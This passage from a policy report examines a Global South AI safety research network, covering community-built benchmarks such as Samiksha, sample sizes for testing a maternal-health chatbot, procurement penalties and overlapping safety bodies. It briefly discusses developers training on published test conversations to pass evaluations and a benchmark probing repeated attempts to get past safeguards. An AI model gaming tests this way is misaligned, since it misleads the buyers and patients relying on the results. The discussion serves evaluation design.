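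A connection between the government and the planned report could raise a similar problem. At the launch, Singh said that someone on his team called Kalika, whose surname he didn't give, had led the work on the company commitments. If he meant Kalika Bali, one of the report's co-chairs helped negotiate commitments that the report may have to assess, and the report should disclose this.

Companies are involved in several ways. Microsoft Research had already worked with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on Samiksha, a community-led evaluation project that Crampton praised at the launch. The Global Center has done separate projects with Google and Meta. Cognizant's position is the most awkward because its AI laboratory is a full member. Cognizant works with many companies and governments on deploying AI, according to Banifatemi, so the Network's advice to governments on what to buy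 could directly affect its sales. The simplest remedy would be to keep Cognizant out of the procurement project.

There is a good case for accepting some of this. Researchers can't study a public hospital's software without the hospital's permission, and having an official partner makes permission more likely. Only the companies have data on how people use their models. Refusing all contact with official partners and companies would make the Network very independent but leave it little to study. The founders' other backers also have interests. The Canadian and British governments fund the Global Center's main projects, and Britain also coordinates the institutes' network, which the Network wants to influence.

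The Network has partly answered the question about companies. According to Digital Futures Lab, the Network's submission to the UN asks for independent evaluation capacity in addition to the industry's own reporting, and for explicit attention to the concentration of power. Aneja told a German magazine in the same month that the Global South serves as a testing ground for AI while the power and profits stay in the North. These are real criticisms of the industry, but they don't name a particular member or supporter, or address the government seat.

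It is fair to say that civil society leads the Network, but too early to call the Network independent. It could quickly strengthen its claim to independence by publishing a list of its funders, the powers of its steering committee and a rule for conflicts of interest. A critical study of a system that India's government or a member company runs would be more convincing evidence.

### Whom does it represent?

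Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* opens with a question someone asked at a 2023 event: "Who will represent the Global South at the AI policy table?" No voters or governments chose the Network's members to speak for them. Aneja's stated goal is to "elevate" perspectives from the Global South in global forums, which is more modest than claiming to speak for billions of people. Ravindran goes further and talks about representing unheard voices.

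The Network doesn't need a mandate for much of its work. If its researchers show that a translation tool gets drug names wrong in Marathi, the finding is true whether or not anyone elected them. A mandate matters more when they set priorities, such as whether the first study of labour markets covers call centres or farm work, or whether scarce money goes to work on gender harms or on cyberattacks. People in Manila and Kampala might choose differently from people in Goa or Rio de Janeiro.

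Asking the public about AI risks is difficult. In a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans, which the Global Center on AI Governance helped to run, about two-thirds of people had only a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. They can say whether a bank refused them a loan or a clinic's new system turned them away, but they are much less able to say which AI risks the United Nations should put first. Any group that speaks for them on that question is therefore partly guessing at their views.

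Elected governments have a better claim to speak for their countries, but some cause the harms in question, as the protesters in Uganda would probably say of the police cameras there. Civil society groups are useful partly because they can say what a ministry won't. The seat for India's safety institute is therefore a problem for representation as well as independence, since it gives one government a role in the Network's decisions while the others have none.

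The Network also has no members based in the Caribbean, the Pacific, the Middle East or Central Asia. A separate coalition, the Global South Alliance, has a wider reach in smaller countries. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Global South Alliance welcomes 13 new members* lists groups from Burundi, Gambia, Nepal and Paraguay, among others, and says that the existing members chose them collectively. That does not give them a public mandate either, but outsiders can at least see how a group gets in. At the launch, Aneja invited people to get in touch but did not explain how the Network had picked its members or how others could apply.

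## How can local testing be turned into safety policy?

Before a harm noticed in one clinic can become a rule, somebody has to record it, classify it with similar cases, build a test for it, run the test whenever the system changes, and set a consequence for failure. The Network's five projects cover some of these steps, and Aneja said at the launch that its benchmarks and evaluations must all eventually feed into public policy.

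Rachel Sibande's hypothetical example of a maternal-health chatbot can help illustrate the steps. A woman in Malawi tells the chatbot that her waters have broken, and it misinterprets this as meaning that she has thrown away water.

### Recording and classifying a harm

Suppose the chatbot replies with advice on storing water, and a nurse hears about it a week later. Her report should include the woman's exact words, the reply, the language, the date and what happened to the mother. Without the exact words, nobody could tell a language error from a medical one. The date matters because the supplier may have changed the model since then.

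Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant called incident reporting "a huge opportunity", according to Digital Watch's transcript. He said companies deploy a model inside an application connected to networks and other data, and any of these parts can fail. If a separate translation program garbled the woman's message, a test of the model alone would miss the error.

Reports are easier to use when everyone classifies them the same way. In their gender project, GxD Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance plan to make this possible with a taxonomy, or agreed set of categories, for gender-related harms, which would support a database of incidents. Without one, one volunteer might file a fake sexual video of a woman running for parliament under disinformation and another under sexual abuse, so a search for either would miss some cases. Chenai Chair distinguished people who misuse a system on purpose from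 those who cause harm unintentionally. A good taxonomy could record the type of harm and the intent separately.

The project could check its categories by having two people classify the same reports independently. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

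If the two agree on 80% of reports and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A low value would suggest that the categories overlap or are vaguely defined.

Karya, the Indian data company in the Network, describes a project called Sanmati in *End of The Year 2025* (2025). In this project, 20,000 low-income women in eight Indian states helped identify gender bias in six languages. Their work produced more than 15,000 "gender-aware" sentences, which Karya will use to build a benchmark for gender bias in Indian-language datasets. The benchmark could help developers find biased data, but it wouldn't show how often AI harms women.

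### Samiksha: a test written by its users

Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project are to build the Network's multilingual benchmarks. With Microsoft Research India, they had already created Samiksha, whose name comes from a Sanskrit word for careful analysis. (The launch transcript has "Samishka" and "CARIA" for Samiksha and Karya.)

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on health between June and August 2025, which they describe in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. They first interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which had already deployed chatbots, and drew eight topics from the interviews, including maternal health and care for elderly relatives. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and another was how to control diabetes without tablets.

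The organisations therefore shaped the topics, while paid workers chose the questions. Twenty-three native speakers, twelve of whom had also written questions, scored three models' answers for 20 rupees per evaluation. The organisations were unpaid and had time for a few interviews, but not for writing reference answers.

The full version is much larger. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report on 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in eleven languages, including Assamese, Punjabi and Indian English. Fourteen organisations advised on the topics. The researchers collected answers from seventeen models, dropped three that gave poor or unusable answers, and had native speakers score the other fourteen. The scorers checked each answer for problems in content and language, and rated how much they would trust it and how well it fitted local conditions.

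The models averaged 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 3. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, came first with 2.68, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last, 0.25 points behind. The models differed most in local and cultural knowledge. Answers averaged 2.65 in Hindi, 2.61 in Indian English, and less in Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi. Different people scored each language, so some of the differences between languages may come from how strict the scorers were.

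A high score doesn't show that a model is safe. An answer with no content problems gets 3 for content, one with a single problem gets 2, and one with two or more gets 1. Leaving out an important detail counts as one problem, and so does being too long. Suppose an answer to a pregnant woman is fluent, friendly and locally relevant but never tells her to go to hospital. If the scorer noticed the omission but was otherwise satisfied, the answer would get:

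(2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.75

This is higher than the best model's average. A scorer with no medical training might not notice the omission. In the pilot, the scorers found accuracy hard to judge, so the full version asked them about trust instead, but people can trust a confident answer that is wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that experts checked a sample of the community's scores and agreed with them. That is reassuring about general quality, but a sample could easily contain too few emergencies to show whether scorers catch dangerous omissions.

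The questions have a similar weakness. Hamna and colleagues found that people who wrote questions from scratch tended to ask for information and seldom described anything urgent. Examples also influenced what they wrote. Several people wrote about rat bites after seeing an example about snakebite. The researchers suggest adding questions from real chatbot records, which include more emergencies.

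The word "community" also needs some qualification, because all fifteen question writers in the pilot used chatbots regularly and fourteen had an undergraduate or graduate education. They probably know much more about daily life in India than a tester in California does, but they may not phrase a question as a farm worker with little schooling would. Microsoft's researchers also helped evaluate Phi-4, a Microsoft model. It would be better to leave that evaluation to the other partners.

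Samiksha is still good evidence that a community can build a large test, and it measures things that translated exams miss. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the law, which is correct but ignores what she asked. A more useful answer would give her the number of a women's helpline or explain that a protection order is different from sending him to prison. Sri Lanka has since run a small version, and Brazil and Uganda have shown interest.

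### Effects that a set of questions can't measure

Two of the Network's projects need a different kind of test. In one, ITS Rio is to develop evaluation methods and try them on the labour market. To find out whether a chatbot puts people out of work, a researcher has to compare workplaces that adopt it with similar ones that don't, because questioning the chatbot can't reveal this.

Suppose, for example, that some call centres introduce a chatbot and go from 100 workers each to 80, while similar centres without it go from 100 to 90. The chatbot's estimated effect is:

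(80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10 jobs per centre

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all twenty to the chatbot. But the estimate depends on how good the comparison is. If managers introduced chatbots mainly where business was already getting worse, it would still attribute too much to the chatbot.

The health project will study whether generative AI tools help doctors and other clinicians. Samiksha's questions come from patients, so they would be of limited use here. A better study would give the tool to some clinics and not others, then compare diagnoses, referrals and time spent with patients. It should also record whether anyone uses the tool. One of the organisations in the Samiksha pilot had built a chatbot that was not widely adopted, because health workers preferred to ask colleagues or search the web.

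AI4GS's *AI for the Global South*, which came out of a researchers' meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, warns that models and products often change substantially before a randomised trial has results. People then fall back on benchmark scores or numbers of users and mistake these for evidence of impact. The remedies it proposes include cheaper data collection and faster surveys. These would help measure outcomes such as referrals, which a clinic can count every week, but a change in employment may take years to appear however quickly researchers collect the data.

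### How many conversations are enough?

The maternal-health chatbot is easier to test because a missed emergency shows up within one conversation. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent emergency conversations in one language and the chatbot misses none. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A chatbot that misses more than about 1% of emergencies would therefore have less than a 5% chance of this result, so a tester who sees it can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of conversations gives approximately the same upper limit.

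To make the tests independent, the tester would need different emergencies, such as bleeding, fits and severe headaches, described by many different women. Three hundred rewordings of "my waters have broken" would mostly test one expression. The tester would also need conversations about ordinary complaints, because a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency but would quickly overcrowd the wards.

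This test can fail good products because it allows no misses. A chatbot that misses only three emergencies in a thousand would fail it about 59% of the time. A tester could allow one miss and keep the same 1% limit, but would then need about 475 conversations.

Testing the chatbot in fifty languages, with 300 conversations in each, would take 15,000 conversations. Even then, if it missed exactly 1% of emergencies in every language, two or three languages would probably show no misses by chance. The testers would also have to start again after a major update.

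Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised this problem at the launch. She said Microsoft would want work as careful as Samiksha's for thousands of languages and probably millions of cultural settings. She also said that testing once before release isn't enough, because a system's behaviour can shift. At 300 conversations per setting, a million settings would take 300 million conversations for each round of testing.

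Paying people to write and score the conversations may not be the main expense. At the Samiksha pilot's rates of 10 rupees per question and 20 per evaluation, 15,000 of each would cost 450,000 rupees, or roughly $5,000. But those rates were for single questions and scorers without medical training. Midwives or doctors have to judge emergencies, and their time costs more and is also needed by their patients. Someone must also recruit and train the workers and check what they write.

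### What could make testing cheaper

A government needs to test a chatbot only in the languages it plans to offer. A Malawian ministry that wanted to offer one in five languages would need 1,500 emergency conversations, compared with 15,000 for Microsoft. It could share some of the work with Zambia and Mozambique, where people also speak Chichewa, though local speakers would have to check the expressions.

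Another way to save money is to let an AI model do part of the scoring. In the Samiksha pilot, two AI judges gave nearly every answer a high score. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scorers' and about 0.40 with each other's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This doesn't prove that the humans were right, since they found accuracy difficult to judge and no doctor supplied correct answers. But a ministry couldn't safely replace its scorers with a judge that agreed with them so little.

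AI judges may do better with a narrow question. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used one to decide whether models had refused a request, and native speakers checked 320 of its labels in each of five Indian languages. Agreement was almost perfect in four languages. In Telugu, the reviewer disagreed with 68 labels, about 21%. Each time, the judge had recorded a refusal where the reviewer thought the model had complied, so on harmful requests the error made models look safer than they were. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements, which suggests that a few difficult expressions can cause many of the errors made by a judge that usually works well.

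Whether the chatbot told her to go to a health facility is also a narrow question, so an AI judge could sort the conversations. A midwife could then check every suspected miss and a random sample of the rest, which is needed to find misses the judge overlooked. After a minor update, testers could begin with conversations that earlier versions had failed. If the chatbot failed those again, they could put off paying for the full test.

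### Attaching a consequence

Test results alone won't make a supplier fix its chatbot if, as Banifatemi argued, being unsafe carries no penalty. Public procurement could create a penalty without a new law. Aneja called it an important lever for shaping markets, although she didn't say what a contract should contain. For the maternal-health chatbot, it might work like this:

1. The ministry states the standard in its call for bids, such as a miss rate below 1% in each language, and an independent tester checks each bidder's complete system.
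2. The ministry pays part of the price at the start and holds back the rest until the chatbot has also passed in real use.
3. The supplier must report incidents and announce any change of model, and the tester then runs new conversations.
4. If the chatbot fails, it passes users of that language to a nurse while the supplier repairs it. If the supplier misses the deadline, the ministry keeps the money or ends the contract.

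Whether a penalty gives a supplier enough reason to fix a fault depends on both the size of the penalty and the size of the test. Suppose a chatbot misses 3% of emergencies, fixing it would cost the supplier $100,000, and the supplier loses $150,000 if the test finds at least one miss. With only 30 test conversations, the chance of finding one is 60%, so the expected loss is 0.6 × $150,000 = $90,000. A supplier that thought only about money would take the risk. With 300 conversations, the tester would almost certainly find a miss, and fixing the fault would be cheaper.

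The best precedent comes from malaria tests. Makers were selling rapid blood tests in largely unregulated markets, and buyers couldn't tell which ones worked. From 2008, the World Health Organization and its partners compared the products and set minimum standards to guide purchases by governments and UN agencies. Jane Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Malaria Journal* in 2019 that the share of products meeting all the criteria rose from 27% in the first round to 79% in the eighth. Some of this rise may have come from weak products leaving the market. Products improved when makers resubmitted them voluntarily, but not when resubmission was mandatory.

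This is encouraging, because many of the buyers were poor countries that couldn't have tested every product themselves. But a malaria test doesn't change after a clinic buys it, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so AI buyers would need to retest much more often.

Amsterdam's attempt to use AI in its welfare office shows why testing has to continue in real use. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* and its partners, the city found that a program for picking out suspicious welfare applications was biased against migrants, and adjusted it. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the adjusted program instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city abandoned the program, and could do so without a contract dispute because it was developing the program itself. A ministry that buys a system needs a contract that lets it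 stop using the system.

### Where the chain can break

A purchasing rule needs a test that every bidder takes, but India has many tests and no common one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no single benchmark is widely accepted and that most published results for Indian languages come from the models' developers, who use different benchmarks. Even scores from the same test can be hard to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, which presents the company's own benchmark for Indian languages, warns against comparing scores between languages because the questions differ.

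Outside researchers have made alternatives. Before Samiksha, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues) collected 90,000 human evaluations of thirty models in ten Indian languages. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is closer to a safety test. Its six open benchmarks cover refusals in Indian languages, social bias and repeated attempts to get past safeguards. They also test whether a model will explain how to enrol in Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, but refuse to help fake an Aadhaar check. A government could choose parts of several tests, but it would have to give every bidder the same selection.

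Testers also need the inside access that Philip Thigo's colleagues lack. Without it, they can send messages to the maternal chatbot, but they may not know which model is answering or whether it has recently changed. AI4GS adds that companies may give different users different versions. It recommends "shadow evaluations", in which researchers work with partial data and state their assumptions openly. A ministry has more leverage than an independent researcher because it can make access a condition of payment.

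Many incidents will go unreported. The organisations in the Samiksha pilot said that women may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't discuss with their families. A woman who asked in secret is unlikely to file a complaint, and she may never learn that the advice was wrong. A contract could require the supplier to search its records for likely unreported incidents, but somebody would have to protect the women's privacy, since a leaked conversation about contraception or violence could put them in danger.

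The next difficulty is bargaining power. A large Indian state could probably insist on all four terms of the contract. Malawi might find that the only supplier refuses, or that changing suppliers would mean losing its records and retraining its nurses. AI4GS warns about this kind of lock-in and about public offices that lack the expertise to oversee complex systems. Several countries could buy together, and foundations that pay for chatbots could set the same terms. Sibande promised that the Gates Foundation would make safety evaluation a standard part of deployment, which would help if the foundation withheld money from systems that failed. None of this would affect a patient who uses a free chatbot on her own phone, because no government has bought it.

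Finally, suppliers can learn to pass the test. If the ministry published its 300 conversations, a developer could train the chatbot on them, and it might then recognise those expressions but miss others. Bhat and colleagues worried about such leaks, so they tested mostly open models, which they could run without sending the questions to the developer. But if the questions stay secret, suppliers and the public cannot point out mistranslations or medical mistakes. As a compromise, the ministry could publish each set of conversations after use and write a new one for the next round, although it would lose much of the saving from reusing a test.

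## Which other bodies do similar work, and do they compete?

Writing new tests for every round takes money and trained people, and several other bodies want both. At the Network's launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras mentioned three of them, according to Digital Watch's transcript. One was an African network for capacity building, which means giving people the skills and equipment to do such work. Another was a Chinese network on safety and capacity building that none of his colleagues seemed to have heard of. He had attended a meeting that morning about the third, a United Nations plan to link capacity-building institutes across the Global South. "There is just too many of these initiatives," he said. He feared that each group would pursue its own small share of the resources, and he wondered how many of them the Gates Foundation would want to fund.

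Ravindran was well placed to notice this because he belongs to several of these efforts. He sits on the UN's scientific panel and the Network's scientific council, and he heads the centre that hosted CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) two months earlier. One topic there was whether people needed a shared repository, and India announced one in February.

The main bodies differ a good deal in what they do and who controls them:

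| Body | Main work | Who runs it and pays | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI safety institute | State testing | Kenya's government | Tested models in Kiswahili with other institutes in 2025 |
| India's AI safety institute | State testing and research | India's government | To sit on the Network's steering committee |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | Advice and training for governments | Southeast Asian governments | Ministers endorsed it in January 2026 |
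| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Research and policy | University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, with Canadian and British money | Developing a classification and registers of gendered harms |
| Asia AI4D Observatory | Research and policy | Four non-governmental groups, with Canadian and British money | First-year studies under way in July 2026 |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools | India, with the OECD and others | Call for tools closed in March 2026 |
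| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation between governments | Member governments, with China as host | 38 signatories, but not fully operational in November 2026 |
| UN capacity-building centres | Training | United Nations | Under discussion in February 2026 |

### Government bodies

Kenya's institute has the clearest record of testing because it took part in the institutes' joint tests. India's institute is harder to assess because it isn't in the institutes' network and so didn't take part. The network still tested models in Telugu and Hindi, apparently without India's institute, and Karya and its partners ran their own tests of Indian languages.

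Unlike a civil society group, a state institute can ask to examine an AI system before a ministry signs the contract, and officials may trust a colleague's findings more than a campaigner's. At a roundtable on African AI safety that followed the Network's launch, Chinasa Okolo called for African institutes that can evaluate AI independently. According to Digital Watch's summary, she compared them to NIST, the US standards agency, but thought African versions would need a different design. Independence would be hard to secure, since the same government may be paying for both the system and the test.

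Leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced a regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), at their summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the network the following January. A council of senior ASEAN officials is to set its direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council.

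The ASEAN AI Safety Network is planned more as a body for advice and training than for testing. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* lists its functions as capacity building, safeguards and preparing regulators. It is also meant to support ASEAN's existing working group on AI governance, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In January 2026 it had a mandate and a host city but no work to assess. The Global South research network's only Southeast Asian member, the Khazanah Research Institute, is also in Kuala Lumpur and could supply the ASEAN network's secretariat with local test results.

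### What Canadian and British money pays for

Two of the research bodies belong to Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a five-year partnership between Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's foreign ministry.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened on 28 September 2025 (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025). IDRC describes it as the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first for policy and governance. Ravindran didn't name the African network he had in mind, but the AI4D laboratories would fit his description. The Hub will study the effects of advanced AI and test ways of reducing the risks, according to ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025). That remit could cover frontier risks as well as local harms, and it leaves more room for frontier risks than the Network's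 five projects do.

The Asia AI4D Observatory started in February 2026, the same month as the Network, and will cover South and Southeast Asia for three years. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) lists its four leaders as LIRNEasia (a Sri Lankan think tank), the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. Their "benchmarking" will compare countries rather than models, covering data, computing power, algorithms, skills, investment and regulation. They will also collect examples of responsible AI in use. By July they had begun the mapping studies and a review of existing AI indices. They plan training, policy work and events for developers in the later years.

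The Network might learn from this which health ministries are about to buy a chatbot, which would help it choose what to test. None of it would show whether a chatbot misses an emergency.

The same two donors are also launching a fund to measure what AI tools achieve, together with Community Jameel, a philanthropic funder. iAfrica reports that the fund is worth £2.75 million, including £1 million from Britain. The research organisations J-PAL and IDinsight will use it to pay for experiments in Africa and Asia. The Network plans a similar project to find out whether AI tools help clinicians, and the fund could either compete with that project or pay for it.

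### India's shared tools

Before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission described a "Trust Commons" that would deal with bias, deepfakes and the watermarking of AI-generated content. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety* reports that India also proposed a common fund to support its shared resources. Such a fund would have partly addressed Ravindran's worry, because groups could have applied to it instead of each approaching the Gates Foundation.

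The Trusted AI Commons has drawn on existing work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, invited developers to submit open-source tools for checking AI systems by 31 March 2026. Its partners included Mozilla, the French developer Mistral AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and ROOST, which is also a member of the Network. The selected tools would go into the OECD's existing catalogue and help shape the Commons, which was still "upcoming" at the time of the call. Building on an existing catalogue is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it is unclear what the Commons will add.

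The Carnegie Endowment describes India's other repository, the confusingly similarly named Global AI Impact Commons, as a platform for spreading successful uses of AI from one region to another. A ministry might find a crop-advice application there and a tool for testing it in the Trusted AI Commons. The Impact Commons is much more like the Observatory's planned collection of examples than like any safety project. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) also treats the repositories as a matter of diplomacy, and presents India's wish for influence as a reason to expect them to carry its name even where partners supply much of the content.

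### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A council makes the decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO may or may not be the Chinese network that Ravindran had heard about.

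*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims for "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

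No member of the G7 or the European Union signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Waico*, a commentary in The Business Times. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all the signatories. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its list includes every country that Caixin Global and the Chinese ministry name. Ten of the 29 are African. Brazil, South Africa and Kenya signed, but India did not. Only Kenya among them also belongs to the institutes' network.

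Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have now joined WAICO, including most of the governments behind the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

Countries that sign the agreement must still approve it. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement about a week later, as Kazakov (2026) reported for the Russian news service Vesti.

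WAICO has therefore had little time to produce anything. The most concrete offer so far is 5,000 training places for developing countries, which came out of the conference that followed the signing. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from a Tsinghua University centre, presents them as a way to spread AI's benefits. Their value for safety depends on whether the syllabus teaches people to find an AI system's faults as well as to use it. The Business Times commentary argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. Training might be one way to do so, because officials who learn on one country's models may later write purchasing rules with those models in mind.

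### Where the work overlaps

The most overlap is in training, which ASEAN, the Observatory, the UN and WAICO's host all plan to provide. The Network's planned multilingual benchmarks will add to Masakhane's benchmarks and the institutes' joint multilingual tests. Both the African Hub and the Network want to classify gendered harms.

Some of this duplication is useful. The two tests of Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba gave opposite results, so a ministry that had seen only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model behaves. Testers can use separate benchmarks to check each other's results, if they publish enough about their methods for someone to explain a disagreement.

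Incident registers work better when they are complete. Suppose forty women in several countries complain that the same chatbot gave them dangerous advice, and four registers each receive ten of the complaints. If the staff of each register investigate a product after twenty complaints, nobody investigates. One shared register would have reached the threshold with half the complaints. The registers could stay separate if they used the same categories and exchanged their records, which is a good reason for the Hub and the Network to agree on one classification of gendered harms.

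Extra training does little harm if it reaches new people, but it is wasteful when the same few officials attend every course because no one else in their ministry works on AI.

The bodies overlap less in what they can do with a finding. A government institute can take a bad result straight to the ministry buying the system, but it may not be free to publish it. A university hub can publish the result but has no power to stop the purchase. The Network also wants to campaign, which would be awkward for an institute and perhaps for a university. The Network and an institute could divide the work. If the Network found that a maternal-health chatbot was missing emergencies, it could publish the result, ask Kenya's institute to repeat the test and press other governments not to buy the product.

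None of these bodies seems to have published an agreement on who will do what. Coordination depends mostly on shared members. The Global Center on AI Governance co-leads the African Hub and helped found the Network, ROOST works on the tools for India's Commons, and Ravindran is involved in several of the bodies. This can work quite well while these people get on, but if one of them leaves, two organisations may lose contact.

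The most concrete example of sharing is the African Compute Initiative, which Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town announced at the African roundtable. It is meant to give researchers at universities across Africa access to cloud services and advanced chips. This would ease a shortage of computing power that none of the Network's five projects addresses.

### Would fewer bodies be better?

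Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the same roundtable, "Stop competing." He was talking about African countries trying to outdo one another with data centres, but his argument also applies to safety bodies. Every organisation needs a director, an office and someone to write reports for donors. In a hypothetical case where donors gave $6 million a year and each body spent $500,000 on these fixed costs, six bodies would have $3 million left for research, while two would have $5 million. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget.

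Specialists are harder to divide among organizations than money, because an expert who sits on four steering committees has less time for testing. Ravindran's posts show how quickly such commitments can add up.

The case for having several bodies is that one can study a subject that another avoids. An organisation of governments is unlikely to investigate how its members watch their own citizens, and WAICO's first signatories include Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar. A project with close ties to India's government might hesitate to examine an Indian welfare system. The African Hub could study either subject, but may be slower to criticise British policy.

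Thigo made a similar point at the Network's launch, when he objected to a handful of institutions deciding which harms to measure. His two views are consistent, because sharing computers, incident records and training materials would save money without requiring anyone to agree on conclusions. Merging the organisations would save somewhat more, but one committee would then choose the questions for everyone, and the extra saving looks too small to justify that.

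Adding more bodies doesn't necessarily give more countries a say, because new ones may recruit the same countries as the existing ones. Malawi has no member organisation in the Network, does not belong to the institutes' network and was not among WAICO's first 29 signatories. Kenya, by contrast, has joined or been courted by nearly all of them.

### Does the money make them dependent?

Counting organisations can also exaggerate how many of them are independent, because the British government is involved in several. It helps pay for the African Hub, the Asian Observatory and the new evaluation fund. It also coordinates the institutes' network, and its AI Security Institute is helping to gather tools for India's Commons. These bodies do have different staff and aims.

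The most obvious risk is losing funding. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. If AI4D shrank as a result, the Hub, the Observatory and anyone who relied on their records would suffer. A three-year grant is a poor fit for a register of harms, which is most useful after it has run for years.

A subtler danger is that donors influence which questions researchers ask. According to the UK government, the evaluation fund is meant to bring people together to "set future research and funding agendas". Local researchers will take part, and the donors may well listen to them. But a researcher in Nairobi who wants to study how a British company treats its data workers will see that the call for proposals is about something else, and she may change her topic without anyone censoring her.

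The Hub has some protection from this because a public university hosts it, so academics such as Shock should keep their posts if a grant ends. Better evidence of that protection would be a donor renewing its grant after the Hub published a report that embarrassed it.

Dependence on China differs from dependence on Britain, which funds research by organisations it doesn't belong to. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is a member. It is also home to frontier developers. When an open Chinese model came first in the community test Samiksha, outside researchers could report the result without permission. If a Chinese model came last in a WAICO test, the secretariat would have to publish the result while answering to a council on which China presumably sits. The secretariat's independence will therefore depend less on the word "independent" in the agreement than on how the council votes and whether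 it must approve publication.

India isn't neutral either. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja spoke of India bringing a "third way" to AI governance, but India has also signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which Tech Policy Press describes as an American-led alliance on critical minerals and AI infrastructure. That weakens the idea that a body can escape US-China rivalry by working with New Delhi, though it doesn't make the Network an American project.

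Governments can limit their dependence by working with several partners. Kenya can learn testing methods in the institutes' network, send officials to train in China and use research funded by Canada and Britain. If one partner makes unwelcome demands, Kenya can turn to another. A research group that depends on a single grant doesn't have that choice, so even a small second source of income could make it noticeably freer to publish its findings.

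## Can countries that do not build frontier models affect how safe they are?

A research group with several donors may be free to publish whatever it finds, but no developer has to act on its findings. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune. Other countries can try to make AI safer by pushing a developer to change its model or by controlling how people use the model within their borders. Controlling use is easier because it doesn't require the developer's consent.

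### National safeguards

Some advocates of AI policy work in the Global Majority see national rules as a last line of defence. International agreements can collapse when a powerful government changes its mind, but a country with its own rules would still have some protection. If a developer stopped testing its chatbot on medical questions, for instance, Ghana could bar public clinics from using it until a local team had tested it. In 2021, Kenya's High Court used national law in a similar way when it ruled the roll-out of the digital identity card unlawful.

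National rules can reduce deployment risk, but they can't keep out a virus that someone abroad has designed with AI. They also depend on a government being willing to restrain itself, and Uganda's police, for example, are unlikely to seek a law against their own use of cameras.

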